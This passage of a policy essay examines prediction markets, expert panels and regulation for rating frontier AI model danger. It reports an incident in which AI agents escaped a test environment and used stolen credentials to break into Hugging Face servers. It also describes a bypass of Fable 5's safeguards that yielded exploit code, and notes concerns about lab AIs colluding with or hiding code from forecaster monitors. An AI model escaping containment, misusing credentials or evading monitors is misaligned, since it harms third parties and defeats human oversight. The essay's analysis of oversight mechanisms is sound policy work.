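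Insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose outsiders reasonably value a contract at 4 cents, but one buyer in ten is an employee who knows it is worth 50. Anyone who offers to sell must charge at least 8.6 cents to avoid losing money on average, since

$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 50 = 8.6$$

Ordinary buyers won't pay more than twice what they think a contract is worth, so many leave. The market gets thinner, so the next false bet moves the price further.

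Markets on danger may not attract many insiders. In the market with $b$ = $1,000, an employee who knows that the risk is 20% when the price is 5 cents would risk her job for an expected profit of about $140, which she might wait a year to collect. The suspicious bets on GPT-5.2 paid far more within a week. If insiders trade where they can profit most, trading will reveal release dates well before it reveals failed safeguards.

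An insider who can influence the outcome is a worse problem. Chakraborty and Das model two people who each have a chance to trade in a market and then vote, and the contract pays out according to the average vote. The two traders could be members of a safety committee whose verdict other people are betting on. If the first member thinks the second is unlikely to trade, she sets the price at her honest estimate of the outcome.

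If the second member is likely to trade, the first does better by sharing the profit with him. Under the logarithmic rule, she moves the price to 80 or 20 cents, which leaves him just enough profit to make it worth pushing the price the rest of the way and voting to match. Because the scoring rule determines where she stops, the price no longer reveals much about what either member believes. A contract on a company's own danger verdict should therefore bar everyone who helps decide the verdict from trading, even if the contract's sponsor welcomes other insiders.

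### Markets inside a company

A developer could also let its staff trade in a private market, where people who have seen the test results could bet legally. Several large companies have tried this for ordinary business questions. Chakraborty and Das list software release dates, which Google's internal markets covered, among the classic successes of prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The markets forecast more accurately than the companies' own experts, reducing the average squared error by about a quarter in the best case.

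Traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. The same bias in a market on an AI model would make the model look too safe. The bias at Google shrank as traders gained experience, but they could learn from sales figures and launch dates that arrived every few months. Traders in a market on catastrophic misuse would get almost no such feedback.

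An internal market would be better suited to questions about filters that can be settled within weeks. The company would have to hide traders' names from managers, or few people would bet against a senior colleague's project. It would also have to give the prices to someone outside the chain of command, because a company that owns the market can ignore an unfavorable price or shut the market down.

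### What outside assessors get to see

Panels can get private facts without asking anyone to break a rule, by signing an agreement with the developer to see its records. They get evidence and explanations as well as a number, but the developer decides which records to share. For its *Frontier Risk Report* on early 2026, METR (2026) received access to AI companies' most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

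In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, the company announced its pilot with four outside assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for one of them, Transluce. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and select internal tests of the models' alignment. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

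Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the conflicts that the Gujarat experiment dealt with. But OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. It also has some influence over who sits on the panel, because each assessor needs its approval and it can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce may publicly explain when a removal has meaningfully affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. This rule seriously limits danger ratings, because the public most needs a rating before a model is released.

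The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but critics doubt that such committees can be. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which was voluntary for OpenAI,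 but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Other researchers agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

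### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside panel also depends on employees who are willing to help it, and in October 2026 OpenAI and three former safety researchers gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to such employees. OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

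Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. As Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, each gave a different account of the reasons:

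- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

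In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also wrote that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak up.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets about its models, and a person who committed a real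 breach could see it as helpful openness.

OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of the four assessors in the November pilot. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, an employee with bad news about a model now has a reason to be careful, because she can't see exactly where the three went wrong. The pilot's rules don't make it easy for her to approach an assessor privately. If OpenAI hasn't approved her in advance, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. A bet on Polymarket would be more private, but nobody could learn from it which safeguard had failed.

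## Does a price "if released" show what release would cause?

When people bet on what will follow if a developer releases a model, the price can be misleading even if every trader is honest, because the developer uses private test results to decide whether to release it.

In a conditional market, the exchange refunds every bet unless a stated condition, such as a model's release, is met. A decision market is a set of conditional markets whose prices someone uses to choose between actions. A regulator might open one market on whether a disaster will happen if a lab releases its new model, and another on whether one will happen if the lab holds the model back. The gap between the two prices looks like the model's uplift.

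### Hanson's proposal

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces decision markets to an article he published in 1999. He soon called their use in government "futarchy". Voters would still choose the goals, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders expected to serve those goals best (Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*). Hanson has also suggested smaller uses, such as an aid organization comparing projects by how much traders expect each to reduce deaths (notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, 2014).

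Knowledge about a decision's effects is usually spread among many people, some of whom would gain by giving slanted advice. A market is attractive because it pays people for being right and gives the decision-maker comparable estimates for each option before the choice.

Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* show how to build such a market by splitting $1 into four contracts. For an AI model, the contracts would cover release with a disaster, release without one, no release with a disaster, and no release without one. Exactly one will pay $1. If the contract on release with a disaster costs 0.28 cents, and the two release contracts together cost 82 cents, traders put the chance of disaster given release at 0.28/82, or 0.34%.

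### A price of 0.34% for a risk of 2.08%

Suppose those prices come from traders who agree on the following facts. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cause a disaster with probability 10% if it is dangerous and 0.1% if it is not. Before deciding, the lab runs a private test that blocks 90% of dangerous models and no others. For 1,000 models like this one, the expected results are:

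| | Models released | Disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models that slip past the test | 20 | 2 |
| Other models | 800 | 0.8 |
| Total with the test | 820 | 2.8 |
| Total if the lab released everything | 1,000 | 20.8 |

A trader's bet counts only if the lab releases the model, which usually means that the model has passed the test. She should therefore pay

$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{release}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.001}{0.82} \approx 0.34\%$$

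Someone who wants to know what release itself would do needs a different number. Statisticians write it with "do", meaning that somebody releases the model whatever the test shows:

$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{do(release)}) = 0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.001 = 2.08\%$$

The price correctly forecasts the risk from models that this lab chooses to release, but treating it as a reason to release is dangerous. If the lab saw 0.34%, decided the model was safe and skipped the test, it would be taking six times that risk. If the test had already blocked the model, releasing it would carry a 10% risk, about 29 times the price.

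Comparing the two conditional prices can even make release look as if it reduces risk. Suppose a dangerous model is a sign that rivals are close to building one too, so holding it back still leaves a 1% chance of disaster, while holding back a safe model leaves none. Every model the lab holds back is dangerous, so the "if not released" price is 1%. Release then seems to lower the risk by 0.66 percentage points, although releasing the model regardless of the test would raise it from 0.2% to 2.08%.

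The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, made the general objection in 2022 that conditional markets give conditional probabilities, which, like correlations, do not prove causation. Hanson had recognized the problem from the start and calls it decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he describes a company whose directors know more than traders about its chief executive. The share price is higher conditional on keeping the executive than on dismissing them, even though the company should dismiss them. He built that example as a worst case and considers the problem rare overall.

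The bias would not be rare for AI releases, because developers test models so that they can hold back dangerous ones. It grows as the test improves. With a perfect test, the "if released" price would fall to 0.1%, while the risk of releasing the model untested would still be 2.08%.

### The trick coin

Dynomight later proposed a thought experiment that Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Twenty-four hours before the market closed, traders would learn which way coin B always lands. Bailey would then flip the coin with the higher price, pay holders of its contracts if it landed heads, and refund the bets on the other coin.

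Everyone knew that A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders pushed the price of B to about 90%. They did this because they would win if B turned out to be the heads coin, and if it was the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

By the close, traders knew what B was, so the market could still pick the right coin. Only someone who relied on an earlier price would have gone wrong. But a variant of the game, which Hanson also discusses, puts the error into the decision itself. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that traders learn what B is. There is then an even chance that the market closes before anyone finds out, and a B contract is worth

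$$\frac{0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx \$0.74$$

Choosing the coin with the higher price would mean choosing B, even though A is more likely to land heads. The difference here is only one percentage point, but if B's chance of heads were 45%, it would still trade above A, at 62 cents.

Manifold's newsletter calls Bailey's set-up an artificial edge case, partly because real decisions seldom come with a promise to reveal the crucial fact just beforehand, though AI releases come fairly close to that. OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra in the weeks between its first warning and the Critical rating. Anyone betting in the first week on harm "if released" would have had to guess what those tests would find and whether OpenAI would withhold the model because of them.

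### Showing traders what the lab knows

Hanson replies that the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. He suggests announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organizers can open a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

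In the example, the lab could remove the bias by publishing one word about its test before trading ended. The price would be 0.34% after "passed" and 10% after "blocked", in each case the true risk of releasing that model. Real results are harder to reduce to one word, publishing some of them would help attackers, and traders would need a reason to believe the lab. The lab would also have to stop testing once trading ended, or base its decision only on what traders already knew.

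Hanson's other suggestion is to base the decision on the market price. If the lab agreed to release the model only when the price was below 1%, regardless of its private test, release would no longer reveal the test result. The price would rise to 2.08%, and the lab would hold the model back. That price would be correct, but the lab would get it only by ignoring good evidence. Using the test, it could have released 82% of such models at a risk of 0.34% each.

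A trader might still reason that the model will be released only if better-informed people push the price below 1%, and so bet as if they had already done it. That reasoning fails for the last trader, because the release might result only from her own trade. But she has a stronger reason to misstate the risk.

### Why the last trader may lie

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the figure for wind. If she says so, the company chooses wind, refunds the bets on solar and pays her nothing. If she corrects the solar figure but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and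 she expects to profit from her correction.

The same incentive could lead a trader to hide an AI model's danger. Suppose the "if released" price is 0.5%, the lab will release the model only if the final price is below 1%, and the last trader knows the true risk is 5%. In a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with $b$ = $1,000, she earns nothing by pushing the price to 5%, because the lab then holds the model back and the exchange refunds her. If she stops at 0.99%, the lab releases the model and she expects to make about $29, so she would stop there if she cared only about money.

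### Releasing models at random

Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a full incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision-maker has some chance of taking each one, regardless of the forecasts. The exchange must also scale up the payoffs for unlikely actions. If the lab released 1% of blocked models at random and the exchange multiplied the payoffs on those releases by 100, the trader who knew of the 5% risk would expect to earn about $71 by telling the truth and $29 by lying.

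If the lab released the model at random and a disaster followed, the trader's multiplied payoff on that one trade would be about $230,000. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn that small probabilities of random selection make rewards highly variable and expose whoever runs the market to large worst-case losses.

The added danger looks modest on average. In the example with 1,000 models, the test blocks 180. Releasing 1% of those at random would add 0.18 expected disasters to the 2.8 that the lab already accepts. But whenever the draw selected a model that had failed its test, the lab would have to release it, despite a 10% chance of disaster, to make future prices more accurate. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to let chance decide their treatment, the people whom the model might harm have not consented.

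A lab would have a strong reason to break its promise at that point, and traders would know it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that forecasters can have an incentive to be honest without knowing the exact decision rule, but they must trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. If they expect the lab to back out, they lose that incentive.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to dynomight's argument, proposes making the random decisions much rarer. The decision-maker would choose at random 0.1% of the time, and the bets would count only then. Otherwise, the exchange would refund everyone and the decision-maker could use the prices freely. Commenters objected that few traders would do research for a 1-in-1,000 chance of being paid. The author answered that the sponsor could offer a subsidy of $10 million instead of $10,000 and insure against having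 to pay it for little more than $10,000. Insurance would make the larger subsidy affordable, but traders may still have to tie up their own money. The lab would also still have to be willing to release a dangerous model at random.

Randomly holding back models that look safe is much easier to accept. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise adopt. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but acknowledges that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. For AI, the estimate that could be biased is the "if released" price, which matters most.

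Even the "if not released" price would improve only slightly in the example, falling from 1% to 0.82% when the true figure is 0.2%, because most of the models held back would still have failed the test. A commenter on Hanson's post suggests fixing this by counting only the bets on random rejections. The two prices would then correctly show how much risk the lab's usual releases add, but they still wouldn't show what would happen if it released a model that had failed.

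Wang and Pfeiffer avoid random decisions by paying forecasters to predict a proxy, a separate piece of evidence related to the outcome. An AI lab could commission an outside test of its filters, keep the result sealed, and let people bet on it. It could settle the bets whether or not it released the model, so no trader would gain by steering the decision. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, software agents trained this way performed nearly as well as a statistical model that had all their information. But the simulated proxy was as informative as each agent's own evidence, and the decision-maker had many rounds to learn how it related to the outcome. A lab has no such history linking its filter tests to catastrophes.

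### A warning that prevents the harm

An ordinary, unconditional market on a model's harm has a different problem, which is that there may be no correct price if a regulator acts on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain model causes a disaster, and the chance of that is 5% without restrictions. The regulator restricts any model with a price above 2 cents, which cuts the risk by 90%. If the model's price is above 2 cents, the regulator restricts it, the risk falls to 0.5%, and the contract is worth only half a cent. If the price is 2 cents or less, the regulator does nothing and the contract is worth 5 cents.

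*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem as faced by company directors and bank regulators. If investors expect a troubled bank to be rescued, they bid up its shares, so the price no longer shows how much trouble the bank is in. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

In Bond and colleagues' model, a regulator can still use the price if it has good information of its own. A price of half a cent could mean a 5% risk that the regulator will reduce, or a 0.5% risk that it will leave alone. A regulator whose own estimate is never off by more than two percentage points can tell these cases apart. It has to be more precise near the 2% limit, where restrictions would cut a 2% risk to 0.2%, and its estimate must be within 0.9 points to distinguish the two. If the regulator's information is much poorer, the model has no stable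 price, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading.

This result means a market won't spare a regulator the work of testing models, since the regulator needs its own tests to understand the price. Announcing a fixed rule for acting on the price doesn't solve the problem. Publishing the regulator's own findings helps only if they are already fairly precise.

Bond and colleagues find that adding a second market on whether the regulator will act solves the problem, however poor the regulator's information is. If the harm contract costs half a cent and a contract on restrictions costs 97 cents, the model is dangerous and traders expect the regulator to deal with it. If the restrictions contract instead costs 3 cents, the model is probably safe. The remedy requires traders who know the true risk and an intervention that everyone can verify. AI regulators could meet the second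 requirement more easily than the first.

Heavy reliance on a price can also make it less informative. In the model from *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), traders face more uncertainty when the government relies more on the price and less on its own information, so they take smaller positions and the price reflects less of what they know.

### Two decision markets in practice

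Researchers have used a decision market to choose which psychology and other social science experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published findings would replicate. They promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. A study in the middle group had a 2-in-17 chance of being repeated, so the organizers multiplied its payoffs by 8.5.

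Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Prices correlated with the results at 0.51, although with only 26 studies the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.71.

The experiment shows that traders can produce useful prices even with random selection and scaled payoffs. It is much weaker evidence about releasing AI models. Choosing a study for replication doesn't affect whether its finding is true, so traders never had to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for making it. The random draws also required only two extra experiments.

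Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, used a decision market in October 2025 to choose research projects for a mentoring programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes nine proposals in three groups. Traders on Manifold bet on how each proposal would do if Geodesic selected it, including whether it would lead to a popular forum post, a paper, and at least ten citations within a year of the paper coming out. Geodesic planned to average the forecasts for each proposal and pick the best one in each group.

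When a reader asked whether it would choose any projects at random, Geodesic said no, because the proposals were similar kinds of action, the market determined the choice, and the mentors were trading in it. Those are mostly Hanson's remedies, and they are reasonable for choosing between student projects. But releasing an AI model and holding it back are much less alike, and the people who know most about the model may not be allowed to trade.

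Some of the citation bets could stay open until September 2027. The final results will cover only the three winning projects. Nobody will know how the six rejected proposals would have done, so the results can show whether the forecasts for the winners were accurate but not whether the market chose well.

### Asking a panel directly

An expert panel involves no refunds, so its organizers can ask, "If the lab released this model today, whatever its tests showed, how likely would a disaster be?" In the example, a well-informed panellist who had not seen the test result would answer 2.08%. One who had seen it under a promise of secrecy could answer 0.34% or 10%, depending on the result. The panel could also estimate the risk if the lab held the model back, which would give the uplift directly.

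Experts can still confuse the two kinds of question, which may partly explain the fivefold jump in the biorisk study. Some may have treated an early match with the virologists as a sign that AI was progressing fast in general, and included dangers that this one ability would not cause. Organizers can reduce the confusion by stating what else stays the same and by reading the experts' written reasons.

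Scoring the panel brings back the selection problem, because organizers can observe the effects of release only for models that are released. Suppose a panel correctly estimates, before the lab tests the 1,000 models, that each would have a 2.08% chance of causing a disaster if released. Disasters will follow only 0.34% of the actual releases, so the panel will look six times too pessimistic. If the organizers give more weight to the members with the best scores, they will favour people who estimate the risk from models the lab chooses to release, rather than the risk a model would pose if released. They could avoid this by asking for the final estimates after the lab's test, or by scoring the panel on laboratory trials that go ahead whether or not the lab releases the model.

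An expert whose high estimate stops a release can't be proved wrong either, which leaves room to exaggerate. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can avoid random decisions by asking a single expert for a recommendation and tying the expert's pay to how well the chosen action turns out. For an AI release, the pay would have to decrease with harm to the public as well as increase with the lab's profits. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer found in 2020 that when a decision depends on experts' reports, the decision-maker can get honest reports only of the recommended action's expected value. The lab still couldn't rely on the risk figures for the options it turned down.

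*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more forecasters compete on accuracy, so that whatever one gains the others lose. It proves that the forecasters have no incentive to influence which action the decision-maker takes, so the decision-maker can always take the best one. The paper tests the method only on AI models in a toy environment. Organizers could try it with two teams of experts on questions about filters, where results arrive within weeks, but on questions about a catastrophe the teams might never learn which of them had won.

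## Could either method decide when a model may be deployed?

A rule for delaying a release has to compare the harm that the delay prevents with what the delay costs. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a disaster if a developer releases a model now, $p_1$ the chance if it first spends some weeks improving the safeguards, $L$ the loss from the disaster and $C$ the cost of waiting. The delay is worth it when

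$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C$$

If the disaster would cost $100 billion and the delay costs $200 million, the break-even fall in probability is 0.2 percentage points.

The rule depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, so a high rating alone doesn't justify one. If a model carries a 5% risk and nobody knows how to reduce it, waiting a month mostly postpones the danger. If a month's work on the filters would cut a 0.5% risk to 0.2%, the delay is worthwhile. The good the model would have done in the meantime, such as finding software flaws for defenders to fix, should count against delaying.

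Larger disasters demand finer judgements. With a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even fall is 0.02 percentage points, which is harder still to detect.

### Can either method see a 0.2-point difference?

Individual experts disagree by far more than the break-even fall of 0.2 percentage points. When forecasters in the laboratory study estimated the risk of a major outbreak, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Market prices are no more precise. Forgone interest alone can keep the price of a one-year contract on a 0.1% risk at almost 4 cents, and a one-cent price step is five times the break-even fall.

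One advantage of panels here is that the organizers can ask the same experts about both cases. An expert who is too pessimistic about one will probably be too pessimistic about the other, so some of the error cancels when the two estimates are compared. In the biorisk study, strong safeguards cut the median expert's estimate by 0.85 points, over four times the break-even fall, though that effect is untested.

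To see how noisy ratings affect the rule, suppose a delay would cut the risk by 1 point for 100 of 1,000 models and by 0.04 points for the other 900. A regulator delays every model with an estimated reduction above 0.2 points. Here, a typical error of "a factor of 5" means that about two thirds of the estimates are between one fifth and five times the true reduction.

| Typical error | Risky models missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Net gain over never delaying |
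| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 2 | 1 | 9 | $78 billion |
| Factor of 5 | 16 | 143 | $44 billion |
| Factor of 10 | 24 | 218 | $26 billion |

Even a very noisy rating is worth using in this example because risky models are common. If only 10 of the 1,000 were risky, using a rating that is typically off by a factor of 5 would cost society about $18 billion more than never delaying anything. The regulator could raise its trigger to 1 point, but it would then miss half of the risky models and gain almost nothing overall. Someone therefore has to estimate how common dangerous models are before choosing the trigger, and the historical record is little help.

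### Who can stop a model today

The European Union has the most formal arrangement. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The Commission chose the members for expertise in areas such as capability testing, misuse and cyber offence. Most work in universities, and no more than three come from any one country. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months.

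Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to use the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before August 2026, when the Commission would gain its full powers of investigation. But the Commission appointed the panel only on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel was in place for about two of those twelve months.

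Since August, the Commission has been able to respond to an alert by demanding access to the model and evaluating it. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The law requires reasons at each step but not a probability. Developers don't need permission before releasing a model, so the panel is better placed to get a model withdrawn than to prevent its release.

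The United States has acted faster and with much less procedure. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for everyone.

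The order was based on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It added that outside and internal testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a broad way past them.

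Anthropic argued from uplift over the models already on the market, a baseline that makes almost any new model look harmless. The government seems to have asked only whether someone could get past the filters. Anthropic warned that this standard would halt nearly every new release, since no developer can build perfect filters. Neither side published an estimate of how much harm the bypass was likely to cause.

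On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

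The government never published the original order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized the lack of information given to the industry and the public, and called on the department to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. The department can issue such private orders without a published standard for other developers to follow.

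Developers' own rules rely mostly on internal judgments about capabilities and safeguards, but Anthropic has also begun using a fixed waiting period. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on making future models more capable. A fixed waiting period doesn't depend on a rating, so nobody can shorten it by manipulating one, but it is the same length for harmless and dangerous models.

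### Abaluck's automatic tripwire

Abaluck proposes giving a much larger role to numbers. Capability thresholds, he argues, may measure the wrong abilities or raise the alarm only after a dangerous change has happened. He would base regulation on forecasts by AI systems with access to the labs' private records:

1. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, builds several AI forecasters on top of different frontier models.
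2. The forecasters get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab.
3. Each separately estimates the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the labs continue as planned.
4. A rule chosen in advance turns the estimates into one headline figure, for example by taking the largest.
5. If the figure crosses a set level, the regulator pauses frontier development and human auditors examine the labs' safety.
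6. Work resumes when the forecast risk from resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Such a system would avoid some problems of both older methods. It could use secret test results without asking employees to leak them, and cover hundreds of questions that would never attract enough traders. It could update its estimates daily, whereas a panel takes weeks. The pause would come with a condition for ending it, which Lutnick's letter lacked.

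Abaluck would run the forecasters in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection. The forecasters would send out only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. The labs wouldn't know which models were judging them, which should make it harder for a lab's AI to collude with a forecaster. A lab that deliberately hid information could lose its authorization to train models, and the people responsible could face prosecution.

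He wants to keep human forecasters and markets. The AI forecasters would use market prices as one input, and labs could give employees money they must use to trade in internal markets. Superforecasters would supply less frequent estimates until the AI systems proved equally good. The AI systems would have to show this by using their inside information to beat outside forecasters on questions that resolve often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster.

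One of his suggested tests concerns AI that improves AI. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made a small neural network train about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Evaluators could repeat the exercise with larger models and check whether the forecasters had predicted the speed-up.

Abaluck regards a 10% chance of extinction within a year as plainly unacceptable but leaves the choice of a limit below that to later work. He concedes that a forecast of what will happen if development continues shows that some action is needed but not which one. Applying the break-even rule requires a forecast of how much each possible restriction would reduce the risk. He also doubts that regulators could entirely prevent an advanced model from hiding code from the forecasters.

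The hardest problem is validation, because success on questions about frequent events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. Abaluck's forecasts at least assume that development continues, so expecting a pause wouldn't lower them as it would lower an ordinary contract's price. But the regulator would intervene whenever a forecast was high, so nobody could ever score the most alarming forecasts.

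Comparing only the largest of several risk estimates with the limit also creates false alarms. Suppose the limit is 2%, the forecasters track ten disasters that each have a true risk of 0.5%, and their errors are independent and typically a factor of 2. At least one estimate will exceed the limit about 21% of the time. This rule can also allow deployment when the total risk is high. Ten independent risks of 1.5% together give a 14% chance of at least one disaster, but accurate forecasts of them would never trigger a pause.

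Noise could also end a pause early. Suppose the true risk from resuming stays at 2.5%, and the regulator lifts the pause after four weekly estimates in a row below 2%. If the errors are again independent and about a factor of 2, there is a 47% chance that the pause ends within a year. Consecutive estimates from the same forecasters would share many errors, so the real chance could be higher or lower. Abaluck's human audit is therefore essential. Before work restarts, the auditors should be able to point to something that has changed, such as a repaired filter.

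If the forecasters are all built on frontier models, they may make the same mistakes about what those models can do, just as copies of one language model agreed with each other in Lorenz and Fritz's tests. Using models from several developers reduces this risk but may not remove it, because developers train on similar data with similar methods.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would leave the judgement to human testers and officials. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he sets out principles for a federal law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of progress. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, well before a public release.

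*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal under which government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a commercial release, or internal training, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but it would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

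In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for a government able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, and that policymakers would still have to create most of what the plan needed, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments.

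Amodei's outline has the same gap, because two reasonable officials could disagree about whether the same test results show "unacceptable risk." A panel could turn the phrase into a procedure by estimating the risk with and without further safeguards, then comparing the difference with a published limit. Amodei's process would fit fairly well with Abaluck's numbers.

Amodei also wants to keep developers legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and both argue that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Liability matters for market-based ratings because it gives developers a reason to buy insurance. If Congress shielded compliant companies from lawsuits, insurers would have much less reason to examine their models.

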